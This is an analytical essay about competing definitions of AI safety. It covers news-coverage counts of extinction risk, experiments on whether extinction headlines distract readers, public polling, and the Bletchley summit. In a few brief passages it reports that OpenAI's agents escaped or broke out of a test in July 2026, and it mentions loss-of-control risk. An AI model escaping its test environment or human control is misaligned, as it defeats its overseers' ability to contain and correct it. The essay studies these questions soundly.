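A broad definition of AI safety lets a company take credit for minor fixes. The company can call its new chatbot safer because it is more polite and makes fewer mistakes, even if it has also become better at helping criminals. Fearnley and Habli warn that when people mix safety with other good qualities, companies can pass off improvements in a model's general abilities as safety improvements.

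Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that a narrow definition such as the Catastrophic Conception lets a company promise to prevent a future catastrophe while it resists rules for the products it sells now. Lazar and Nelson described something similar in *AI safety on whose terms?* in 2023, when large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems.

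Both complaints are fair, which suggests that a definition alone won't keep companies honest. A safety case might do more. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and the British nuclear industry began making such arguments more than 60 years ago. A company that had to write one for its chatbot would have to make and support specific claims, for instance that the chatbot was very unlikely to help anyone make nerve gas. Fearnley and Habli think the broadening of "safety" could improve safety cases, because developers would have to specify which harms they had considered.

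### Does a broad term get everyone a hearing?

In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that different groups can share without agreeing on exactly what it is. President Biden's 2023 executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, for example, dealt with civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons, so people with very different concerns could all support it.

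But using the same word can hide a disagreement about what it covers. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* counted independent audits and protection from discrimination as part of safety. California's vetoed 2024 bill was mainly about AI that might cause mass deaths or enormous financial losses. Wang points out that a model could meet either standard and fail the other. Calling both "safety" doesn't help a government with a limited budget decide which to test for first.

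At the British institute, for example, the broad definition had helped bias researchers get heard, but it didn't protect them when ministers dropped their subject.

A very broad definition of safety can also give the people who work on it too much to do. Fearnley and Habli describe how "safety" has expanded to cover milder harms and new kinds of harm, so that some researchers now want safety tests to measure how a chatbot affects its users' emotional wellbeing. After the Bletchley summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

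The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking America's workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination as well. The comparison is a good one, except that Americans who face discrimination at work can go to a different agency. When a government sets up only one new institute for AI, people who study bias have a strong reason to insist that bias is a safety issue too.

### Does a narrow name bring clarity or isolation?

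A narrow name does keep people from mistaking "existentially safe" for "safe". A machine that killed thousands of people every year but could never wipe out humanity might be existentially safe. Nobody should call it simply "safe", though the very low standard in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* would allow it.

Terms with narrow meanings can also be broadened. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Harris raised a serious point about whose safety governments were discussing. But if "existential" includes a disaster in one person's life, the word no longer distinguishes extinction from other harms.

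The fear that talking plainly about extinction would isolate people looks weaker than it did in 2017. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes how the campaign group ControlAI spoke plainly to British lawmakers about extinction, although some people had advised it to focus on "current issues". It briefed more than 150 of them in little over a year, and 112 supported its campaign on extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation. These are the campaigners' own figures, lawmakers who agree to a briefing may already be sympathetic, and supporting a campaign is easier than passing a law. Still, far fewer politicians would have put their names to the campaign if they found the subject ridiculous.

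ControlAI used the word "extinction", which voters and politicians already understand, so it didn't need to teach them the phrase "existential safety". Even Krueger doesn't always use that phrase. When raising money for Evitable, a new group that wants to stop the race to build superintelligence, he introduced himself as "a long-time AI safety researcher". In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he writes that people again use "AI safety" as shorthand for existential safety, although it also covers more. He doesn't think the confusion has hurt the discussion much.

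The two fields can also have separate names without being enemies. Häggström, a mathematician who defines AI safety by its focus on existential risk, keeps it distinct from AI ethics and has tried to work in both. He expected each side to be telling the other to be quiet, but nearly all the demands he found came from AI ethics. The safety researchers he talked to rarely objected to ethicists' work. He admits that he is mostly on the safety side, and he relied on his own reading of the literature, not a systematic count. Safety researchers may also make fewer such demands because people who already have the public's attention have little need to ask others to give it up.

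## How much of the news about AI concerns extinction

In a count of English-language news about AI's dangers from January 2022 to October 2024, about one article in 14 mentioned extinction. That is a smaller share than some complaints about the coverage would suggest. Crawford and Calo wrote in 2016 that hypothetical dangers had dominated public debate about AI, and Jecker and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existential risk grabs the headlines.

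Some media researchers complain instead that AI coverage isn't critical enough. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* mentions a critic of "AI panic" who thinks journalists put possible extinction ahead of real problems such as discrimination. But it also cites several studies that found AI coverage to be led by industry and generally positive.

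### Counting 16,312 articles

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos searched a database of online news for 41 terms, such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "facial recognition". They kept the 163,314 articles from national news outlets whose politics the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated, and were able to download 42,853 of them, from 27 countries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then picked out the articles that described actual or possible harm from AI and summarised each harm in a sentence. It found 47,731 harms in 16,312 articles.

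Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries by hand. They started from a list of risks that other researchers had compiled from government and company policies, and added categories it lacked, including environmental damage and existential risk. They defined existential risk as the possible extinction of humanity or collapse of civilisation. GPT-4o then sorted the remaining summaries.

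Allaham and colleagues give the share of the 16,312 articles that mentioned each kind of risk, from which the approximate numbers of articles follow:

| Risk | Share of articles | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Societal risks | 50.6% | 8,250 |
| of which economic, such as lost jobs | 25.3% | 4,130 |
| of which deception and manipulation | 18.5% | 3,020 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 32.9% | 5,370 |
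| of which privacy | 13.6% | 2,220 |
| of which discrimination | 13.0% | 2,120 |
| Cognitive risks, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% | 2,320 |
| Content safety risks, such as fake pornography | 8.29% | 1,350 |
| Existential risks | 7.24% | 1,180 |
| Environmental risks | 1.86% | 300 |

The six main categories add up to 115%, because one article can mention several risks. A story about a company that replaces its call centre with a chatbot, which then leaks customers' addresses, would count under both societal and legal risks. Other articles may be missing from the table because the researchers left out six further categories, including false information and technical failures, which GPT-4o had been too poor at recognising.

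For every article that mentioned extinction, nearly two mentioned discrimination and between three and four mentioned economic harm, so extinction did not dominate the news about AI's dangers in these years, at least by number of articles. People who worry about AI's use of electricity and water have more reason to feel crowded out, since extinction appeared in about four times as many articles as the environment did.

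Allaham and colleagues' figures show that most of the dangers in the news were smaller than extinction. The researchers also conclude that the press seemed more concerned with tangible, present risks than with superintelligence. Their categories don't quite show that, because they sort harms by subject and not by whether the harms have happened yet. "Economic risks" covers both people who have lost their jobs and forecasts that millions will. One of the researchers' examples is that AI might one day invent financial mechanisms too complicated for any human to understand.

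The 7.24% is also a share of only the articles about harm, and most articles about AI reported no harm. Existential risk accounts for just under 3% of all 42,853 articles the researchers downloaded, though some of those may have had little to do with AI, since the search terms included "virtual reality" and "weapons system".

### Differences by region and politics

Extinction got the most attention in Europe and the Middle East, where about 9% of articles on AI's harms mentioned it. The share was 6.7% in North America and lowest of the six regions in Africa. In every region, societal risks got the most coverage, followed by legal risks. The share for societal risks was highest in Africa (55.6%), and the share for legal risks was highest in Oceania (38.3%).

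Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1% of their articles on harm, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning ones. They mentioned environmental risks less often, at 0.7% compared with 2.4%. Outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as "least biased" mentioned nearly every kind of risk less often than those on the left and right. The study doesn't explain these differences, and the gap on existential risks is small enough that a few editors with a strong interest in the subject might account for it.

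Some of the regional results depend on very few articles. Right-leaning outlets in Oceania, for example, mentioned existential risks in 23.1% of their articles and societal risks in 61.5%, the percentages that 3 and 8 articles out of 13 would give. In some regions, one country supplied most of the articles. Israeli outlets supplied 92% of those from the Middle East, and British outlets about two-thirds of those from Europe. US outlets supplied 43% of the whole collection, and Latin America is missing.

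### How reliable is the 7%?

The biggest weakness is that the researchers could not get about three-quarters of the articles they wanted, which had disappeared or were behind a paywall or sign-up page. Newspapers that charge their readers may well write about AI differently from free ones. Extinction's overall share would be nearly 13% if it were twice as common in the missing articles as in the others, and about 4.6% if it were half as common. Even at the higher figure, extinction would be well behind economic harm, unless the missing articles also differed in how often they covered economic harm.

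GPT-4o also sorted the summaries unreliably. The two researchers agreed almost perfectly, but the model matched their category for only 64% of the summaries. Many of its other choices were defensible, but the researchers judged that it had put about 15% of the summaries in a plainly wrong category. It was particularly bad at identifying summaries that described no harm. The researchers found 97 of these among the 1,060, and the model identified about five.

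It did much better on extinction, finding 36 of the 38 summaries that the researchers had labelled existential. But it also wrongly put about 12 others in that category. If it made mistakes at the same rate across all the articles, the true share would be nearer 6% than 7%.

The instructions to the model, as printed in the study's appendix, contain a mistake. They define "existential threats" as risks from unequal access to AI, "with a particular focus on issues of fairness, accountability, and transparency". That definition belongs to a different category, ethical risks, and was evidently copied into the wrong place. GPT-4o seems to have gone by the label instead, since it could hardly have found 36 of the 38 using that definition. The mistake might still explain a few of the summaries that GPT-4o wrongly added.

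### The category decides the answer

The same three researchers published another count six months later, which seems to give a very different answer. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covered the same period in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. This time the researchers used seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI's risks. Of 7,983 American articles that reported harms, 1,604, or 20.1%, belonged to the category "AI system safety, failures and limitations".

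That figure does not show that extinction is taking over the news. "AI safety" often means preventing extinction, but the category used here is far wider, covering nearly everything from a broken vase to the end of humanity. It includes machines that pursue their own goals, machines that could cause mass harm, programs that make mistakes, programs that nobody can interpret, and the possible rights of AI systems.

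American outlets' coverage of AI safety varied with their politics. Left-leaning outlets wrote about weak products, such as a chatbot that relied on "crude guardrails that can be easily broken". Right-leaning outlets concentrated on dangerous abilities and wrote of humankind perishing in "some sort of existential catastrophe". Allaham and colleagues illustrate this contrast with quotations but don't count how many articles fit it. Right-leaning outlets also published only about 6% of the American articles, and roughly three-quarters of those came from Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller.

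A broad category can also obscure differences in coverage of present harms. "Discrimination and toxicity" appeared in 1,616 American articles, only 12 more than AI system safety. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it in 36.1% of their articles and left-leaning ones in 24.9%, but the two groups often described different injustices. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on the arrest of a woman who was eight months pregnant, after facial recognition software wrongly flagged her as a carjacking suspect. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives.

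The two studies also file the same subjects under different headings. Going by their definitions and examples, these stories would land as follows:

| Subject of the story | January 2025 study | July 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence wipes out humanity | Existential risks | AI system safety |
| A chatbot keeps breaking down | Technical failures, left out of the results | AI system safety |
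| A chatbot explains how to make a biological weapon | Content safety risks | Malicious actors and misuse |
| A data centre uses too much electricity | Environmental risks | Socioeconomic and environmental harms |
| Mortgage software discriminates by race | Legal and rights-related risks | Discrimination and toxicity |

The environment was the least covered risk in the results published in January, at under 2%. In the results published in July, the most common category in the American press, at 37.4%, included the environment along with lost jobs, weak regulation and the race between AI companies. Both studies cover the same months, so the difference doesn't reflect a change in coverage over time.

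How the studies treat biological weapons matters more for the dispute over extinction, because many who fear an AI catastrophe are thinking of engineered diseases. Neither study counts those stories together with stories about superintelligence. The 7.24% is therefore a reasonable estimate for extinction and the collapse of civilisation, but probably too low for catastrophic risk in general.

GPT-4o sorted more accurately the second time. Its average score across the categories rose from 0.60 to 0.90, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and wrong inclusions and where 1 is perfect. It scored 1 on AI system safety, although the researchers tested it on only 300 summaries. The July study's count is therefore more reliable, but it measures something less useful to this dispute. Its sample was also less complete, since the researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they found.

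### What an article count leaves out

Both studies count an article that mentions extinction only in its last paragraph the same as one wholly about extinction, which makes extinction look more common as a main subject than it is. The BBC's story about the mild open letter of 2015 ended with Hawking's warning about the human race, so it would presumably have counted as a story about existential risk even with a calm headline.

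Other omissions could make extinction look less important in the news than it was. In Chapel Hill in 1968, McCombs and Shaw separated major news items from minor ones, because a front-page story affects the public agenda more than a paragraph on page 14. Neither count of AI news does this or includes readership figures. Suppose that 7 articles in 100 mention extinction and each has 100,000 readers, while the other 93 have 10,000 each. Extinction would be in 7% of the articles but 43% of what people read. These numbers are invented, and they aren't evidence that stories about extinction are ten times as popular as others. But critics who say that extinction "grabs headlines" are talking about prominence, so a count of articles can't fully answer them.

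An average over 34 months also doesn't show short peaks in coverage. The period begins eleven months before ChatGPT came out and includes the spring of 2023, when Hinton left Google and the heads of the main AI companies signed the statement on extinction. The subject could have dominated the news for a few weeks that year and still averaged 7% over the whole period.

### Earlier counts of the British press

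A study of headlines comes closer to measuring prominence. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 headlines about AI from British newspapers between 1 January and 30 May 2023 and sorted them by theme. The largest theme, "Impending Danger", had 248 headlines, or 37%. Another 173 explained what AI was or announced a new product, 89 described a useful application, and 77 described errors or misuse.

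The 37% includes headlines about dangers other than extinction. One of the headlines in "Impending Danger" is about Musk's warning of "annihilation", but another is the Daily Mail's "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk". Roe and Perkins don't say how many there are of each kind. They think the theme was sometimes sensational, and from their figures, alarm of some sort seems to have been the most common way to attract readers to a story about AI that spring.

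Tabloids and broadsheets both ran alarming headlines about AI. Impending danger was the subject of half the headlines in the Daily Star, 47% in The Times, 32% in The Guardian and 29% in the Daily Mail, though the Daily Mail figure is based on only about 30 headlines. Roe and Perkins found few clear differences between left-wing and right-wing papers. The monthly number of headlines rose from 38 in January to 195 in May. They stopped collecting headlines on 30 May, the day the one-sentence statement on extinction came out, so their study misses most or all of the headlines about it.

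Five years earlier, Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined 760 articles about AI published over eight months by six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about new products and other industry announcements, from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Journalists seldom asked whether AI was the best solution to the problems that companies said it would solve.

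Musk appeared in 12% of the articles, or about 90. His appearances are a poor measure of interest in extinction, because he was also selling cars with self-driving features. Roe and Perkins attribute to this research the view that the British press concentrated on existential threats at the expense of more urgent dangers. That view is hard to reconcile with the research's main finding, that the press concentrated on companies' products.

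Complaints that coverage is too friendly to industry and that it is too frightening may have the same explanation. The Oxford Internet Institute links the friendly coverage to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting. Sofge gave a similar reason for the bad headlines of 2015, saying that reporters in a hurry quote whoever is famous. Reporters who rely on chief executives will print their product announcements, and would also print the statement about extinction that the same executives signed in 2023. Testing this explanation would take a record of who was quoted in the stories about extinction, which none of these counts includes.

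### After October 2024

Both large counts end in October 2024, so the 7% does not cover the news of 2025 and 2026. The counts predate Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the call for a ban on superintelligence, and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. They also predate the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which would be awkward to classify. In the July 2025 scheme it would fit easily under AI system safety, along with chatbots that make mistakes. In the January scheme it could be a technical failure, a cybercrime or, if the article mentioned losing control of superintelligence, an existential risk.

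## Whether extinction headlines lessen concern about present harms

Even if stories about extinction are a small share of AI news, they may still distract the people who read them. Applied to public opinion, the distraction hypothesis is that these readers come to care less about biased software, false information and lost jobs. The best test so far found no consistent sign of this, although one of its results suggested it.

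### Four groups of readers

In 2024 the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. In each experiment, one group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, along with the opening lines of each story. A second group read five about harms AI already causes, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none.

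Real headlines differ in tone as well as subject. A tabloid's story about killer machines might frighten people more than a sober report on hiring software just because of its tone. Hoes and Gilardi therefore had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times. This made the comparison fairer, but it probably also made the extinction stories tamer than some that people had read, such as the 2015 story with a picture of the Terminator.

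In Study 1, conducted in February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi call this measure "capability", and they came to think it mixed up how likely an outcome is with how much it would matter. Someone may be sure that AI will produce clumsy fake videos but think they hardly matter, and may also think that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone but that it would matter enormously if it did.

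In Study 2, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons therefore answered separate questions about likelihood (the chance of an outcome within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it happened). Study 3, in June, used all three measures with 4,800 Americans.

The extinction headlines did raise people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. This is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a full point. People still rated present harms as more likely than extinction.

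Respondents rated the impact of human extinction and job loss about equally. This is odd if they took the question literally, since extinction would also end all jobs. Perhaps people find it hard to rate the impact of something they don't expect to happen.

### The awkward result

This is how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings of present harms:

| What people rated | Study | Change | P-value | P-value after correction |
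|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | under 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its P-value is below 0.05, or 1 in 20.

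Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 predictions, which they had registered before collecting the answers. With that many tests, three or four would probably look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. Correcting for this means raising the P-values, so that each result has to be stronger before it counts.

In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. After correction, the result just missed the conventional 0.05 threshold for significance. But a p-value of 0.051 is hardly weaker evidence than one of 0.049, so missing the threshold isn't a good reason to ignore the result.

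A better reason for doubt is that the larger Study 3 didn't repeat it. Ratings there rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance. Working back from the P-value gives a range of plausible effects from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. The studies also differed in other ways. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen present harm, while people in Study 3 rated all of them. It isn't obvious why either difference would make the effect disappear.

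Six of the seven changes in the table are increases. Some of the seven come from the same people, so they aren't independent evidence, and only one is significant after correction. Still, they look more like fear of one danger adding to fear of others than like distraction. Someone who has just read that AI might kill everyone may find it easier to believe that it will also spread lies.

The article's title says that extinction narratives "do not distract", which is slightly stronger than its finding of no consistent evidence that they do. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that talk of distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to the problems AI causes now. Arvind Narayanan, one of the critics of the 2023 extinction statement, responded to the article by saying that he had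 been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

### What five headlines can't test

Reading five headlines takes a minute or two, but agenda-setting works by repeatedly bringing a subject to mind. After two years of front pages about superintelligence, a person might stop thinking about biased hiring software without deciding that it matters less. A questionnaire would probably not detect this, because asking people about present harms reminds them of those harms.

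Rating scales also let people report high concern about several risks at once. A reader can rate both extinction and job losses nine out of ten, but editors have limited space on the front page and ministers have limited time. The experiments measured private opinion, so they don't show whether editors or ministers neglect present harms. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), also treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions.

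The experiments also didn't test whether extinction stories displace coverage of present harms, because they compared people who read about extinction with people who read nothing and didn't make anyone choose what to read. A newspaper may run a story about extinction in place of one about hospital software that passes over sick patients, and readers who never hear about the software can't worry about it.

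Hoes and Gilardi's headlines made people slightly more afraid of extinction without consistently reducing their other worries. That effect weakens another possible objection, that short texts seldom change anyone's mind. The objection does have some support. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which 2,440 American adults read about the rapid development of AI. Being told that human-level AI might come soon made them slightly more anxious about their jobs but hardly affected which policies they supported.

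### Which dangers people fear most

Polls measure opinion after years of real news, though they can't show how the news affected it. YouGov (2025) found that 43% of Americans were concerned in June 2025 about AI "causing the end of the human race on earth", up from 37% in March. Over the same period, the share who were *very* concerned rose from 58% to 63% for deepfakes and from 45% to 50% for dependence on technology. These changes are small for a June poll of 1,112 respondents with a margin of error of about four points, but they don't suggest that one fear was replacing another.

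September 2026 was a harder test, because Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic reached far more people than a similar post by Jan Leike on leaving OpenAI in 2024, which had drawn 6.1 million views, according to Fortune (2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found at the end of the month that 53% of American adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, about the same share as in March.

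In an October AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry was still jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night.

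When pollsters ask about several dangers, extinction usually comes well behind the more familiar ones. In early 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens about the effects of technology. The shares who were very or somewhat concerned were:

- 84% about misinformation
- 83% about personal privacy
- 79% about children's development
- 76% about government surveillance
- 41% about a technology causing the end of the human race

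The last item covers any technology, so some of the 41% may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. Other surveys differ on which AI concern ranks first. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reports that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control led a list of 16 concerns. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* describes a Pew poll in which job replacement was the main fear.

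Quinnipiac's September poll, in which 73% of adults were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", seems to contradict YouGov's. Much of the gap may be due to wording, since it is easier to be concerned about something that could potentially threaten survival than about something that *will* cause the end of the human race, as YouGov put it. Quinnipiac also asked after a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and a month in which researchers warned that everyone might die. The effects of wording and news can't be separated using these two polls alone.

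Even then, most people worried more about human misuse of AI than about superintelligence. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

People can also believe in a danger without giving it much thought. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended in early June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two, so only about 2% thought it was likely and did.

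*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. This counts against the view that extinction has taken over the public's agenda, at least before September 2025. It is little comfort to people who study present harms, because voters who rank AI low are presumably not thinking much about biased software either. Extinction risk and present harms may both be losing more attention to other subjects than to each other.

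### Support for limits on superintelligence

Most Americans polled want limits on superintelligence, but which limits they choose depends on the options the pollster offers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, used a survey of 2,000 adults from September and October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the text that respondents read first. That text defines "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". It also mentions "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and says many researchers think such AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

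After reading this, 64% of adults said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI (30%) or that nobody should do so until it was proven safe and controllable. Two-thirds called possible human extinction a good reason not to build it. But extinction didn't stand out, since between 61% and 66% said the same of every risk on the list, including changes to human society and values.

The Future of Life Institute also reports that 64% supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37% supported both. These people may have wanted a pause followed by slow progress, or may have agreed with anything that sounded careful.

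Surveys that make people choose between policies show this better. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. One of the policies was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Common Dreams reported that in September the firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

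| Poll | What people were asked to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Data for Progress | A pause in advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options for the pace of AI development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

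Support for the same ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no rules to safety standards. The 68% support for the Sanders bill might also fall if people were offered another option, since they could only support or oppose it. The results came out the day after Coxon resigned, so that support wasn't simply a reaction to his post.

In late October, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. It is fair for a campaigner to say that most Americans are against superintelligence, and for an opponent to reply that most prefer regulation to a ban.

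### "Safety", "security" and "extinction" as words

No published experiment seems to have asked people the same question about AI with only the words "safety", "security" and "extinction" changed, which is surprising given how much effort researchers and governments have put into choosing between them. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* reports an older experiment that swapped "AI", "robots" and "AI and robots" in a question about careful management, and the answers didn't change. But "robots" and "AI" may mean much the same thing to most people, while "security" suggests enemies and "safety" suggests accidents.

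Some polls can't be used to compare concern about extinction with concern about present harms, because they combine different issues in one question. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly. That figure would include people who only wanted to protect their bank details.

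In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% of both Democrats and Republicans supported mandatory safety testing before release. Testing for national security was supported by 65% of Republicans but only 56% of Democrats. The word "security" may therefore appeal more to Republicans, as the Trump administration's choice of words would suggest. But the two proposals were different, so the wording may not explain the gap.

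Trippenbach and colleagues came closest to testing extinction as a message. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn from a list of 18, and asked which in each set was the most compelling and which the least. The list had three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

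They suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to care about dangers they have never experienced, though they admit they haven't tested these explanations for AI. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction. In the mental health category, one unpopular line about a chatbot therapist was enough to lower the average.

That test took place before OpenAI's agents escaped. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one argument for safety rules worked with all the groups. It began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then moved to the agents' escape, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to represent the country, but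 this argument would probably not have worked if thinking about one kind of danger displaced concern about the other.

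## Whose concerns reached governments, funders and journals

Concern about extinction may crowd out present harms when a few people choose a summit's topics or decide which researchers get grants, even if headlines about extinction don't distract readers from those harms.

### How one word set the agenda at Bletchley

In November 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken codes during the war. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended. "Safety" could have meant anything from biased hiring software to human extinction, so the government used the word "frontier" to narrow it.

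Frontier AI meant, roughly, general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of the day. AI companies liked the term too, and that July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The hospital software that passed over sick Black patients only predicted medical bills, so it was not frontier AI, and the organizers of a summit on frontier AI did not have to include it.

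The organisers wrote beforehand that they didn't want to downplay bias, misinformation or mass automation, but thought national governments and other international bodies were already dealing with them. This is a reasonable division of labour if those governments and bodies do their part. Countries need each other's help to protect themselves from a machine that escapes human control, whereas a British court can handle a case about biased hiring in Leeds without help from China.

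At the 2023 AI Safety Summit, three of the four roundtables on risk were about misuse, sudden leaps in AI ability and loss of control, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights, fairness and equality. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants disagreed about which risks should come first, and many wanted governments to tackle all current harms at once.

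The guest list was more balanced than the programme. The government invited the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, but also the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. Before the summit, bodies such as the Royal Society and the British Academy hosted events where other people gave their views.

More than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress and Amnesty International, still signed an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. They objected that it was a closed event focused too much on remote existential risks, and that the companies building the systems were helping to shape the rules while the workers and communities most affected had little say. Technology professionals also asked Sunak to prioritise ethics, in an article from Britain's professional body for computing that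 Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite.

The complaint about companies applies best to the summit's second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, reached an agreement on testing new models. Civil-society representatives attended some of that day's discussions but weren't parties to the agreement. China wasn't a party either, although it had signed the summit's main declaration the day before.

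In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union called fairness, privacy, bias and human rights "critically important". They welcomed the work of "existing fora" on these subjects but devoted their own agenda to frontier risks, which they would study together and address through policies, tests and research. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction.

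That programme led to new government bodies. Britain set up a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million earlier in 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the summit. The United States announced its own institute the same week, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed within about a year. The British institute's remit was wider than the summit's agenda, because it was meant to study bias as well as loss of control. It later stopped working on bias and removed "safety" from its name.

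Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the summit was a marketing ploy at which nothing substantive happened. This seems too harsh. Participants discussed, for instance, whether to treat a model as dangerous until its developer proves it safe. Price thinks NASA should have accepted the same burden of proof before launching *Challenger*. The participants didn't adopt the rule, but several governments now employ people to test models, which hardly any did before.

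### The shrinking list in the international report

At Bletchley the countries also agreed to support a scientific report on AI's risks, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The first full edition came out in January 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) followed in February 2026. Their main headings show what had dropped out:

| Type of risk | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
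|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyberattacks; biological and chemical attacks | Fake content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems; bias; loss of control | Unreliable systems; loss of control |
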